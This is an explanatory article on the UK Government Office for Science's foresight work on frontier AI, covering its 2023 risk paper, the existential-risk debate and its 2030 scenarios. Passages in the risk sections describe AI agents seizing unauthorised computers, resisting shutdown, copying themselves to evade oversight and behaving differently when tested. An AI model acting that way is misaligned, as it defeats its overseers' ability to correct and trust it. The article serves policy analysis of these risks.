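# The UK Government Office for Science and its foresight work on frontier AI risk

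## The office, its role in science advice and its earlier reports on AI

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and cabinet. Most of its work is not about artificial intelligence (AI). In December 2026, its home page featured reports on supply chains and on adapting to a changing climate. Since 2023, the office has also studied what the most capable AI systems might do by 2030 and what could go wrong. It wrote the paper *Future Risks of Frontier AI* for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It also drew up five scenarios for AI in 2030, which it rewrote in June 2026.

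### The office and its head

*Government chief scientific adviser*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, traces the adviser's post to 1966, when Harold Wilson appointed the zoologist Solly Zuckerman. GO-Science dates from July 2007, when the government merged an earlier science office into a new department for universities. The adviser heads GO-Science and reports to the prime minister and the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant. The role is not defined in statute, unlike the chief medical officer's.

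Advisers usually come from outside government, and much of their job is to bring other people's expertise into it. Sir John Beddington, who held the post from 2008 to 2013, called it "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion." The present adviser, Professor Dame Angela McLean, took up the post in 2023 after serving as chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence. The UK Government noted then that she was the first woman to hold it. McLean (2025), in *Celebrating excellent science advice at the heart of decision making*, likewise credited scientists inside government and in the wider research community. She signed the foreword to the AI scenarios of June 2026, and GO-Science still listed her as its head that August.

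The Government Office for Science's *About us* page describes the office as operationally independent and working across all of government, but administratively part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). In practice, the department handles the office's money and management, while the office answers to the prime minister and the cabinet secretary on scientific matters.

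BIST is GO-Science's third parent department in four years. The office belonged to the business department until February 2023 and then to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which oversaw the government's AI policy. The National Audit Office's *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026) gives 21 July 2026 as the date when the government moved science and innovation out of DSIT and created BIST. Under the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy and for the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, passed to the Cabinet Office. GO-Science therefore no longer shares a department with the officials most likely to use its work on AI. It is hard to judge how much that matters, since the office has always worked across departments and its head reports to the centre of government.

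The office is small. An official description from before 2023, reproduced in the National Oceanography Centre's *Government Office for Science* entry, gives up to 80 permanent staff, while another count gives 150. DSIT, by comparison, employed an average of 3,831 full-time equivalent staff in its last full financial year.

GO-Science does not draft laws or spend programme budgets as a policy department does, or investigate and fine companies as a regulator such as Ofcom can. Its July 2025 *Annual Statement of Compliance with the Concordat to Support Research Integrity (2024-2025)* describes a programme of projects that reflects the adviser's own priorities. This gives the office some freedom to raise awkward subjects, but nobody has to act on its findings, so its influence depends on access to ministers and the quality of its work.

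### Channels of advice

Advice reaches ministers by several routes, some very fast. The most routine is the network of departmental chief scientific advisers, which GO-Science coordinates. The National Audit Office counted more than 20 of them in *A Short Guide to the Government Office for Science* (2017). They meet weekly to share information and work on problems that cross departments, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser helps to recruit them and set their objectives. Many still do research. The foreign ministry, the FCDO, appointed Professor Sir John Edmunds, an infectious disease modeller on secondment from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine.

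In an emergency, the office convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) to advise COBR, the committee that runs the government's response to a crisis. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser and the chief medical officer chair SAGE together, and its membership changes with the emergency. The Institute for Government notes that after the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, the chief scientific adviser had to rely on a smaller group of experts with security clearance. The same constraint could apply to any AI assessment that draws on classified intelligence. The chief scientific adviser can also call a precautionary SAGE meeting on an emerging risk before ministers have activated COBR.

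The Council for Science and Technology, an independent committee of experts, works more slowly. The adviser co-chairs it, GO-Science supports it, and it writes to the prime minister on questions that no single department is responsible for. Civil Service World's *Burnham advised to create cross-government chemicals taskforce* (2026) reported in August 2026 on one such letter, in which the council warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that responsibilities for the chemicals sector were "fragmented across departmental agendas".

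GO-Science also does its own research. For a rapid project, it gathers experts from universities, industry and government at one roundtable and publishes a summary of their views, which it distinguishes from government policy. Its Rapid Technology Assessments are short introductions to technologies, written for policymakers, and include one on AI. Its Foresight programme produces the longest studies, and the programme's futures team produced the AI scenarios.

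### Foresight, scenarios and forecasts

As a general term, foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to improve decisions made now. With a capital F, it is the name of the GO-Science team and programme that do this work. A government white paper proposed the programme in 1993, and it began in 1994, before the office existed.

Its method starts from the difference between a scenario and a forecast. A forecaster might tell a water company deciding whether to build a reservoir that demand in 2045 will most likely be 10% higher than today, with a range on either side. A scenario writer would instead describe a few different versions of 2045. In one, summers are hot and the local population has grown; in another, a large factory has closed and households reuse water. The company then asks how the reservoir would perform in each. If it would be useful in all of them, the company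 can build it with some confidence. If it would be useful only in the first, a smaller scheme that can be expanded later may be wiser.

A forecast gives the likelihood of an outcome and can later be checked against what happened. A scenario only has to be plausible and coherent, and GO-Science attaches no probability to any of its own. This suits a subject on which experts disagree too deeply to give useful odds. It also makes scenarios hard to judge afterwards, because a set that covers enough ground will nearly always contain something resembling what happened. And scenarios can only partly show how much to spend against a danger, since that depends on how likely the danger is.

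British officials also use the word "scenario" in another sense. The National Risk Register, to which the adviser and the departmental network contribute, is a list of "reasonable worst case scenarios" for civil emergencies. An event qualifies only if its chance of happening in the UK within five years is at least one in 20,000. Each scenario in the register therefore has a likelihood and describes a single bad event, whereas a Foresight scenario describes a whole state of affairs, including both good and bad.

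The AI scenarios also have an unusually short horizon for Foresight work. The first looked about seven years ahead, whereas the Government Office for Science's *Research at GO-Science* page defines Foresight projects as in-depth studies of major issues 20 to 80 years ahead. Past subjects include flooding, obesity, land use and the ageing population. A short horizon makes the work more useful to officials who have decisions to make now, but the work can also become outdated sooner.

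### Reports on AI before 2023

The government's foresight teams had turned to AI at least three times before the Bletchley summit, with a different question each time.

The Cognitive Systems project ran in 2002 and 2003 under the Office of Science and Technology, a predecessor of the Government Office for Science. It was among the first projects of the Foresight programme in its present form. Its organisers asked what computer scientists and brain scientists could learn from one another about perception, memory, learning and decision-making, and whether they could build better artificial systems together. They commissioned reviews of research in both fields and concluded that closer collaboration was worth pursuing. Risk was a small part of the project because its purpose was to find promising science. The reviews became a book in 2005, and the research councils, which distribute public money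 for science, later funded joint projects.

The second piece of work was much slighter but drew far more publicity. In 2006 the Horizon Scanning Centre, part of the office that GO-Science replaced in 2007, published about 250 short papers on developments that might matter over the following fifty years. The consultancy Outsights and the polling company Ipsos MORI prepared one on the legal standing of robots. They suggested that within 20 to 50 years machines might become intelligent enough for societies to grant them rights, along with duties such as paying tax, and that the state might then owe them support. Newspapers reported this eagerly, but in 2007 several British roboticists criticised the paper as shallow and a distraction from nearer problems, such as military robots and who should be held responsible when an autonomous machine causes an accident. No policy came of the paper. Horizon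 scanning deliberately collects remote possibilities, and readers can mistake one of them for a prediction, as happened here.

GO-Science published *Artificial intelligence: opportunities and implications for the future of decision making* in November 2016, when Sir Mark Walport was chief adviser. Machine learning was by then in everyday commercial use, and the report dealt with the practical questions of how government and others could use systems that find patterns in large amounts of data, and what safeguards they would need. GO-Science said AI could make public services more efficient and decisions better informed. The risks it described were bias carried over from the data, decisions that nobody could explain, loss of privacy, and uncertainty about who was responsible when a system made a mistake.

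The report's most durable point concerned the official who is supposed to check the system's advice. If the official always accepts that advice, the decision is in practice automatic. If the official overrules it and turns out to be wrong, colleagues may call the choice reckless. Putting a human in charge is therefore weak protection unless the organisation also makes it safe to disagree with the software. A year later the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on such questions, although work by the Royal Society and the British Academy on data governance influenced that decision at least as much.

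Over these fourteen years the subject moved from the prospects of a research field to how public bodies use its products. The 2016 report dealt mainly with systems built for one task, such as ranking cases or predicting demand, so an official could at least list the decisions a system would affect. Large language models made such a list harder to write. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, one model could write computer code, answer medical questions and draft a fraudulent email, and its developers had not planned each of these uses. Risk now depended on what a model could do for any user and how quickly that was changing.

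### The papers for the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak's government called the summit to build a shared international understanding of these risks. On 26 October 2023, a week before the summit opened, the government published three documents to inform the talks. The accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, explains the purpose of each document.

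Of the three documents, the main one was DSIT's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (2023), which covered the capabilities of current systems, how they might improve, and the dangers of misuse, harm to society and loss of control. A panel of outside experts reviewed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Paul Christiano, known for his research on keeping AI under human control; and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist often sceptical of large claims about AI. The second document, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, drew on intelligence assessments and covered how AI could help attackers. The press release names no author for it. GO-Science wrote the third, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which became Annex A to the discussion paper. It covered the main uncertainties in the technology's development, the risks that future systems might pose,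 and scenarios out to 2030.

The three papers divided the subject partly by time, and GO-Science covered the furthest and least certain period. It could rely on measured performance much less than the other authors could, which was a good reason to give the job to a foresight team.

The status of the papers was ambiguous. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, presented them as the first formal summary by any country of the risks from frontier AI. DSIT states on the discussion paper's page that it "does not represent government policy". A government can publish an assessment of a danger without deciding what to do about it, so the inclusion of a risk in these papers does not show that ministers had accepted it as a basis for action.

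For the summit, the government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. In October 2023 these were mainly large language models such as GPT-4, then the most capable model behind ChatGPT.

"General-purpose" excludes narrow systems, such as a tool built only to design proteins, even if they might be dangerous in the wrong hands. The second half of the definition is relative, with no fixed threshold for ability or computing power, so the frontier moves whenever a developer releases a better model. This kept the term from going out of date, as a threshold written in 2023 soon would have. But it also means a model can drop out of the category without becoming any safer, because a newer one has passed it. The definition also meant that GO-Science, in a study of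 2030, had to assess systems most of which did not yet exist.

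## How the October 2023 paper assessed the risks

### The evidence and who supplied it

GO-Science gathered its evidence for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* between April and September 2023. Its staff read published research, much of it in preprint, and consulted more than 50 experts. They labelled the paper "Not a statement of government policy" and asked readers to challenge its conclusions. Their survey of what models could do is now out of date, since it was written when the agent program AutoGPT often got stuck in a loop, but readers can still check their reasoning about risk.

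The acknowledgements list 50 people. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind contributed, as did staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The academics included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Shannon Vallor, a professor of data and AI ethics at the University of Edinburgh; and Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who studies how societies govern new technologies. Officials from 18 public bodies also took part, including the Treasury, the intelligence agency GCHQ and the Food Standards Agency.

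That is a wide group for six months' work, though it leans towards technical people. Seven of the 50 worked at Google DeepMind, and the list includes no trade union or consumer group. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing whom GO-Science had consulted, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* that the summit papers summarised the research well. But she wanted more academics from language technology and the social sciences involved, because she thought the consequences for society were too important to leave to large technology companies.

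GO-Science also attributed opinions to "many experts" or "some" without saying how many people held each view or who they were. In November 2023, McLean told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the disagreement was not between commerce and academia, and that one reason for such a wide range of opinion was the lack of evidence (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

### Forecasts and artificial general intelligence

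GO-Science called numerical forecasts of future systems "a limited tool". Forecasters had one clear trend to work from, known as scaling laws: over the previous decade, larger models trained with more computing power ("compute") had scored better on standard tests. Researchers had also reported "emergent" skills, such as multiplication, that small models lacked and larger ones had. If such skills do appear at some threshold of size, forecasters cannot use a smooth curve of past scores to predict which new ability comes next. Some experts doubted that many skills were truly emergent, and thought the models were following instructions in the prompt or matching patterns in their training data.

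Outsiders were at a further disadvantage because developers knew more about their next models and disclosed little about the training data. Experts also disagreed about how to measure progress. GO-Science said forecasts could leave out what people might achieve by combining several AI systems, and how law, workplace culture and public attitudes might slow or speed adoption. Forecasters often drew on a narrow pool of expertise. Surveys of expert opinion went back to the early 1970s, but they used different questions and definitions, and sometimes small or self-selected samples.

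Most of these criticisms are fair, but several apply equally to scenarios, whose writers also make assumptions and rely on a limited group of experts. GO-Science also made forecasts in words. It thought it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years if their developers kept access to data, compute, money and skills, and it printed the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, on which "almost certain" means 95 to 100%. It said in passing that numbers work better alongside expert judgement, and this seems to have been its real position.

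The experts agreed on little, including when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. GO-Science defined AGI as machine performance at or above the human level across most cognitive tasks. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, the estimated date for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068. The experts GO-Science spoke to gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. GO-Science presented this range as a sign of uncertainty and did not claim that the group was statistically representative.

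The experts' dates, which ranged from 2025 to never, reflected a disagreement about method. Some expected that, with enough money, adding compute and data to existing designs would produce the missing abilities. Others thought scaling would reach a limit and further progress would need new architectures, better algorithms and improved hardware. Many stood somewhere in between. GO-Science listed four things that could hold back the scaling approach: a shortage of compute, a plateau in the scaling laws, a shortage of high-quality training data, or slower adoption than developers hoped for. These gave officials specific developments to monitor, which the range of dates did not.

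GO-Science also warned that many of those who predicted AGI soon had a commercial interest in doing so. A company that seems close to a breakthrough attracts investors, as well as users whose data can improve its models. Independent experts generally could not inspect the models to check such claims. GO-Science thought these incentives "highly likely" to influence what people in the industry told others, in private as well as in public. The estimates of five to ten years therefore deserve some caution, although they could still be right. This warning is compatible with McLean's remark to the Lords, which was about how dangerous AI might be rather than how soon AGI might arrive.

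GO-Science therefore based its assessment on what models can do and the setting in which people use them. A model that finds software flaws better than any human but cannot plan a journey would fail most definitions of AGI. A criminal could still use it to do great damage, and a company's security team could use it to protect its systems. An official who waited for experts to agree that AGI had arrived would miss both uses.

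### Eight categories of risk

GO-Science expected future risks to fall into eight categories, based on the problems already visible in 2023. It gave few examples, so most of those below were added for illustration.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| New capabilities for a malicious actor | A terrorist group uses a model to help design a biological weapon |
| Misapplication by someone who means no harm | A clinic diagnoses patients with a general chatbot that nobody has tested for the purpose |
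| Poor performance in the intended use | A recruitment model marks down qualified applicants because of bias in its training data |
| Unintended results of interaction between AI systems | Trading systems at several banks react to one another and drive prices down |
| Effects on society, politics and the economy | Automation removes jobs in one region faster than new ones appear |
| Loss of human control and oversight | An autonomous agent takes over computers it has no permission to use in order to finish a task |
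| Overreliance that people cannot undo | A public body loses the staff who could do the work when its system fails |
| Public concern that reduces the benefits | Patients refuse a useful screening tool after a scandal over a different one |

The last category is the only one in which the harm comes from people not using AI. By including it, GO-Science counted excessive fear as a risk that a department would need to consider when deciding whether to adopt a system. The categories also overlap. For example, if an agent at one bank escaped its limits and set off a crash, the case would fit at least three of them.

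The list is most useful for checking that an assessment has left nothing out. GO-Science did not rank the categories by likelihood or severity, so assessors cannot use the list to set priorities. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) covered similar risks but took a scale of harm from the National Risk Register, on which a "catastrophic" event means more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in losses. The committee found little consistency in terms or methods across the literature, including the summit papers, and asked the government to publish a taxonomy and register of AI risks.

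### The argument about existential risk

In an endnote, GO-Science defined existential risk as "a risk of human extinction or societal collapse", and noted that definitions vary. A long failure of power, payments and food supply might count as collapse even if most people survived, so someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible could still accept that AI poses an existential risk under this definition.

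The argument depends on several conditions. First, a model would have to gain or be given some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or finance. It would then have to be able to manipulate those systems and defeat any safeguards. The damage might follow directly or through a war that the model's actions had started. It could be a side effect, or it could result from a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues its objective in ways that its developers did not intend and that conflict with human norms, for instance by gathering power. Finally, the damage would have to be severe enough to meet the definition.

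GO-Science described three ways this might happen:

- **Misalignment.** A self-improving system that can act in the physical world without oversight pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and it can avoid correction or shutdown.
- **A single point of failure.** Competition gives one company a technical lead, and its model comes to control several vital systems, or to underlie the models that do. Poor safety or misuse then makes those systems fail in unexpected ways.
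- **Overreliance.** People hand more and more control to AI until they depend on systems they do not understand, and they cannot contain a failure when it comes.

These routes require different capabilities from AI. In its executive summary, GO-Science said that to pose an existential threat, AI would have to develop faster than the safeguards against it, take control of critical systems and resist being turned off. The third condition applies only to misalignment. In the other two cases, a system could do great harm without resisting shutdown if a country depended on it too heavily to turn it off. Someone who read only the summary would therefore think an existential threat required more advanced AI than the full paper suggests.

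The experts pointed to five capabilities that would make an existential threat more likely: acting autonomously over a series of steps towards a goal, evading shutdown or oversight (for example, by copying itself to another computer), cooperating with other highly capable AI systems, self-improvement, and situational awareness. A model with situational awareness might recognise a test and behave differently from how it would in use, causing its developers to miss the danger. There was some agreement on this list, but no agreed way to measure the capabilities. Experts also disputed whether such capabilities could emerge unplanned. If they could, a legal ban on building them would be less effective.

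The conditions in this chain are probably linked, which would make the whole chain more likely than if they were independent. A system capable of defeating its safeguards, for example, would also be better at gaining control of other systems. If there were four conditions, each with a one in ten chance, the chance of all four holding would be one in 10,000 if they were independent, but one in ten in the extreme case where one capability brings all the rest. GO-Science did not attempt such a calculation and had no data for one.

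The paper listed possible technical defences, including making a model's decisions easier to understand, aligning it with human intentions, limiting the tools it can use, setting tripwires that shut it down when it misbehaves, and preventing it from escaping its limits. Experts disagreed about whether a reliable off switch was feasible, partly because they could not tell whether future models would develop a goal of avoiding shutdown. Some also thought future models would probably be good at persuading users to carry out physical tasks for them. If so, limiting a model's own tools would offer less protection.

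Governments could also require developers to report large training runs, assess containment and shutdown as part of their risk management, and allow inspections from development through to use. GO-Science recommended none of these as policy. It warned that oversight would achieve much less if countries cooperated little and only a few of them applied it. Some of the paper's five scenarios explore this situation.

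### What "insufficient evidence to rule out" means

GO-Science concluded from this argument that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI if it is misaligned or inadequately controlled. The executive summary adds "misused" to those conditions.

The conclusion contains no probability, so people who put the risk anywhere from one in a million to one in three can accept it. Officials could not use it to compare AI with the floods and pandemics in the National Risk Register, where every entry has a likelihood. It is also compatible with the next sentence of the summary, in which GO-Science reported that many experts thought the threat "highly unlikely".

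The phrase "highly unlikely" is hard to interpret. On the intelligence yardstick printed in the paper, it means a 10 to 20% chance, which would be an extraordinary level of risk for the collapse of society. But in the body of the paper, GO-Science reported that many experts saw a "very low likelihood and few plausible routes", which sounds more like the yardstick's "remote chance", at most 5%. GO-Science did not record whether the experts had the yardstick in mind, and they probably meant the words in their everyday sense.

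The conclusion also leaves open who bears the burden of proof. A medicines regulator makes the manufacturer show that a drug is acceptably safe before it goes on sale, whereas most software needs no such proof. Failure to rule out catastrophe would be a reason to hold a model back if AI were regulated like medicines, but at most a reason for more research if it were treated like most software. McLean discussed the comparison with medicines before the Lords committee, though she noted that others had argued vigorously against it. She explained that AI had not yet reached even the first stage, because nobody had devised an equivalent of the test-tube and animal tests that new drugs undergo.

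She also said that the case for catastrophe lacked an "engineer's description". She could describe in detail each step from a single case of swine flu to a global pandemic, but no such description existed for AI. That gap weakens any confident prediction of disaster, but it does little to support a confident dismissal, since investigators had only begun to look for the steps.

GO-Science therefore made the defensible but weak claim that nobody had shown the danger to be impossible. The pathways and the list of five capabilities were more useful because a testing body could base experiments on them.

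### Headlines and the prime minister's speech

The press concentrated on the one sentence. City AM's headline, "No10: We can't rule out AI posing 'existential threat' to humanity", attributed the finding to the prime minister's office, although GO-Science had marked it as outside government policy. The article reported that the threat was "highly unlikely", but attributed this view to GO-Science's own experts rather than to many of the experts the office had consulted. The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, also led with "insufficient evidence" but then reported the low likelihood and the pathways. Landi (2023), in *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*, said the government had laid out its "evaluation" of AI.

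Ministers had encouraged this reading by publishing the papers on the day of Rishi Sunak's speech, which the UK Government announced in the same press release. According to several academics in the Science Media Centre collection, Sunak spoke of terrorism, chemical weapons and human extinction, announced an AI Safety Institute, and promised not to "rush to regulate" a technology that nobody yet fully understood. He saw the uncertainty as a reason to study AI before legislating. DSIT reached a similar conclusion in the main summit document, the *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, which ended with a call for more research. GO-Science had described the same uncertainty without saying which policy followed from it. McLean later told the Lords that the main document might be called "a sort of call to arms", and that her office's annex was "a piece of honest brokerage".

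### Academics and the objection about present harms

The academics' comments are an imperfect guide to opinion on the GO-Science paper because many were responding to the speech or to DSIT's discussion paper, which the Science Media Centre's heading wrongly attributed to GO-Science. They disagreed largely about the burden of proof. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath thought it premature to regulate on the basis of "perceived existential threats". His research suggested that language models had no emergent reasoning abilities and so no hidden dangerous ones. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham thought it was too risky for society to wait for evidence of harm, and wanted safeguards in place well before anyone was certain that superintelligence was near.

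Others objected that talk of distant catastrophe drew attention away from people AI was already harming. Mike Cook of King's College London called the claims about extinction a distraction. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge complained that the summit left out the concerns of most people, such as digital skills and how to work with powerful AI tools. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was relieved that the papers covered near-term risks more than he had expected, but criticised them for neglecting AI's environmental impact. GO-Science had given that subject only a few sentences and listed energy use among the topics that needed more work.

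GO-Science had largely conceded the wider objection in advance. It argued that future risks would include more acute versions of present ones, so money spent on today's harms would also prepare for some of tomorrow's. It said that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient". That argument holds when the same measure addresses both. Outside access to models, for example, helps auditors look for both racial bias and deception. But removing bias from recruitment software does nothing to stop a model copying itself to another computer, so a government still has to decide how to divide its money between such measures. GO-Science also left detailed discussion of present harms to other publications, which made its paper look more focused on the future than its argument was.

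### The House of Lords report

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found some evidence that priorities had shifted. During 2023 the government closed both the AI Council, which had advised on the growth and use of AI, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Its Foundation Model Taskforce, whose original brief included wider adoption of AI, became the AI Safety Institute, with a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that the government had "pivoted" towards safety and security. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, attributed the closures to a need for agility. Both closures came before the GO-Science paper was published, so it cannot have caused them.

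The committee concluded in its February 2024 report that government attention was moving "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It asked ministers to give more weight to innovation and appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers to the institute. It expected the most immediate security dangers over the next three years to come from AI making existing crimes easier, including cyber attacks, disinformation and child sexual abuse material.

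The peers went further than GO-Science on existential risk by giving dates, which later readers could check. They thought it almost certain that no such risk would materialise within three years, and "highly likely" that none would within a decade. They also called the overall likelihood a "remote chance". These judgements are inconsistent on the intelligence yardstick, because "highly likely" safety for ten years leaves a 10 to 20% chance of the risk materialising, and a remote chance is no more than 5%. The peers, too, were probably using the terms loosely.

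The committee was less reassured about catastrophes short of extinction. It judged an event with thousands of British deaths unlikely within three years but could not exclude one. Citing McLean's evidence, it warned that there were no agreed indicators that such a danger was approaching, and called this an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and their warning signs.

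## How the first five scenarios were built

The October 2023 paper contained only short versions of the five scenarios for 2030. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains the full narratives and an account of the method. GO-Science first chose the uncertainties that mattered most and reduced each to two opposite outcomes. It then discarded most of the possible combinations and wrote up five of the rest as narratives. Across both publications, it consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government.

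### Uncertainties and axes

GO-Science began with a list of 27 "sub-uncertainties", drawn from published research and expert workshops. They included whether AI systems would improve themselves, whether chip supplies would hold up and how the public would feel about the technology. The office then grouped them into five critical uncertainties, factors that are important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. For each, it drew up an axis of uncertainty, a scale between two plausible but extreme outcomes.

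| Critical uncertainty | One extreme in 2030 | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement; systems respond to requests under human oversight | An early form of AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Large companies own most models and control access to them | Start-ups and open-source developers run many models of their own |
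| Safety | Safeguards keep pace with the technology, and people can interpret the models | Companies deploy systems before fully evaluating them |
| Level and distribution of use | AI is part of many daily routines, and the public is positive about it | Businesses offer few attractive products, and the public is negative |
| Geopolitical context | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources, and there is more conflict |

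GO-Science treated factors that were important but fairly certain as background to all five scenarios. It assumed, for example, that frontier models would keep improving over the next few years, that a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, and that AI would make existing harms such as disinformation worse. This kept the number of axes down, but officials cannot use the scenarios to test how a plan would fare if one of these assumptions turned out to be wrong.

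GO-Science called the two-outcome axes an "unrealistically binary simplification" but accepted them to keep the work manageable. Each extreme also combines things that need not go together. High use, for instance, comes with public approval, although people may rely on a technology at work and resent it. GO-Science recommends in its glossary that axes be independent of one another, but these were not. Experts expected high capability to go with control by large companies, because only they could pay for the computing power.

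### From 32 combinations to five

Five axes with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. To reduce them, GO-Science combined expert workshops with General Morphological Analysis. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes the method as a way of modelling a problem without numbers. Analysts list the variables and the possible values of each, then judge whether each pair of values from different variables could exist together. They don't have to decide whether one causes the other. They then discard any combination that contains an incompatible pair.

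The five axes form ten pairs, and each pair of axes has four possible pairs of outcomes, so the experts had 40 pairs of outcomes to judge. Ruling out one of these removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes can still vary in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways.

GO-Science published some of the experts' reasoning but not the full matrix of 40 judgements, so the example below is only illustrative. The experts gave reasons for thinking that certain outcomes fitted together, and the example uses those reasons to rule out the opposite pairs.

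| Pair ruled out | Possible reason | Newly removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access and high cooperation | Countries find it hard to cooperate over models that nobody controls | 8 | 24 |
| Less safe systems and high use | People and businesses avoid systems they do not trust | 6 | 18 |
| High capability and high cooperation | Powerful AI sets off an arms race | 3 | 15 |
| Open access and high use | Large companies are better at winning mass adoption | 2 | 13 |

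Each pair after the first removes fewer than eight combinations because earlier pairs have already removed some of them. GO-Science also ended with 13, but other sets of exclusions would give the same number, so the match does not show which pairs it rejected.

Analysts usually apply the method to much larger problems. Ritchey's example has seven variables with six values each, or 279,936 combinations, and he says the pairwise test can remove 90% or even 99% of a typical set. Experts could read through 32 combinations in an afternoon, so the main benefit for GO-Science was probably that its experts had to explain why two outcomes did or did not fit together. The test can also miss impossible combinations, because three outcomes may be compatible in pairs but not all together, just as a household may be able to afford any two of three purchases but not all three.

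Experts then voted on the 13, which helped GO-Science choose five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting". This was the least rigorous step. The most popular candidates may resemble one another, and voters will probably prefer a dramatic future to a dull but likely one. GO-Science did not publish the number of voters or the voting rule. In *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, Johansen uses the same technique with a more ambitious aim, to characterise the entire range of possible outcomes. Five scenarios are much easier to use in a meeting, but they cover only part of that range.

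In the last stage, GO-Science turned each combination into a narrative, with events in 2025 that led towards it and estimates of how widely different groups had adopted AI. It based these estimates on the story, not data. It also illustrated the report with AI-generated pictures and kept faulty ones, including one of experts signing a table, to show the technology's limits.

### The five scenarios and their scores

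In the finished scenarios, GO-Science replaced the two extremes with scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for access means models are open.

| Score for | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
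| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into autonomous agents that need less computing power than the large companies' models. The companies need a few weeks to catch up, and in that time attackers and careless users do serious damage. Academics use the same tools to develop vaccines and new materials for storing energy.

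"AI Disrupts the Workforce" is about systems that mostly work as their operators expect. Large technology firms sell narrow but very capable tools for office work, driving and robotics, and employers in accounting, IT and transport cut jobs. Productivity rises, but so do unemployment and inequality, and the public turns against AI.

The AI "Wild West" scenario has many suppliers, some of them in authoritarian states, and only moderately capable models. Criminals clone voices and faces to commit fraud on a scale that the authorities struggle to handle. New digital businesses make up for some of the jobs lost to automation.

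In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a large company releases a system that it calls AGI. The system passes the agreed safety checks, and some employers use the gains to shorten the working week. But evaluators cannot tell whether the system is behaving well or has recognised that it is being tested, and by then the economy depends on AI.

In AI Disappoints, systems keep making mistakes, and investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing. Safety researchers make progress because the technology develops slowly. Most people are indifferent to AI, and some companies hide their use of it in case it puts customers off.

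### What the set leaves out

No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation. High cooperation features in 16 of the original 32 combinations, so the five scenarios include nothing from half of the possible combinations. The experts thought high cooperation fitted well with controlled access, safe systems and high use, but a world with all of these would be largely good, and GO-Science had decided to exclude such worlds.

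The lack of a cooperative scenario weakens one of GO-Science's main recommendations, stronger international collaboration. The office called this a "low regret" policy because it would help in every scenario. That is a reasonable view, but these scenarios can't be used to look for the drawbacks of cooperation, such as a treaty that protects the companies already in the lead or commits the UK to a bad rule.

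The scores for access and safety leave another gap. Both scenarios with open models score 1 or 2 for safety, and the three with controlled access score 4 or 5. An official using the set to test restrictions on open models would therefore find no scenario in which open models were safe or closed models were dangerous. Yet GO-Science noted that open models allow more people to find faults, and that an undetected flaw in a dominant closed model could spread widely. This gap is arguably the more serious for policy, because a government can restrict open models by law but cannot bring about global cooperation alone.

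The scores are also rough. GO-Science's definition of the safety axis includes bias, but the scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce gets 5 for safety even though companies in it use AI to make decisions without effective checks for bias.

### No new policies and no good futures

GO-Science wrote all five scenarios "policy off", meaning the UK government takes no new action on AI before 2030. If a scenario already included a licensing law, officials could not use it to find out what such a law would change. This approach also meant the office did not have to guess what ministers would do.

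This rule makes the scenarios less realistic. The office made plausibility its first principle, yet conceded that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" for so long. The rule applies only to the UK. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, other countries change their regulations and British industries ask for the same treatment.

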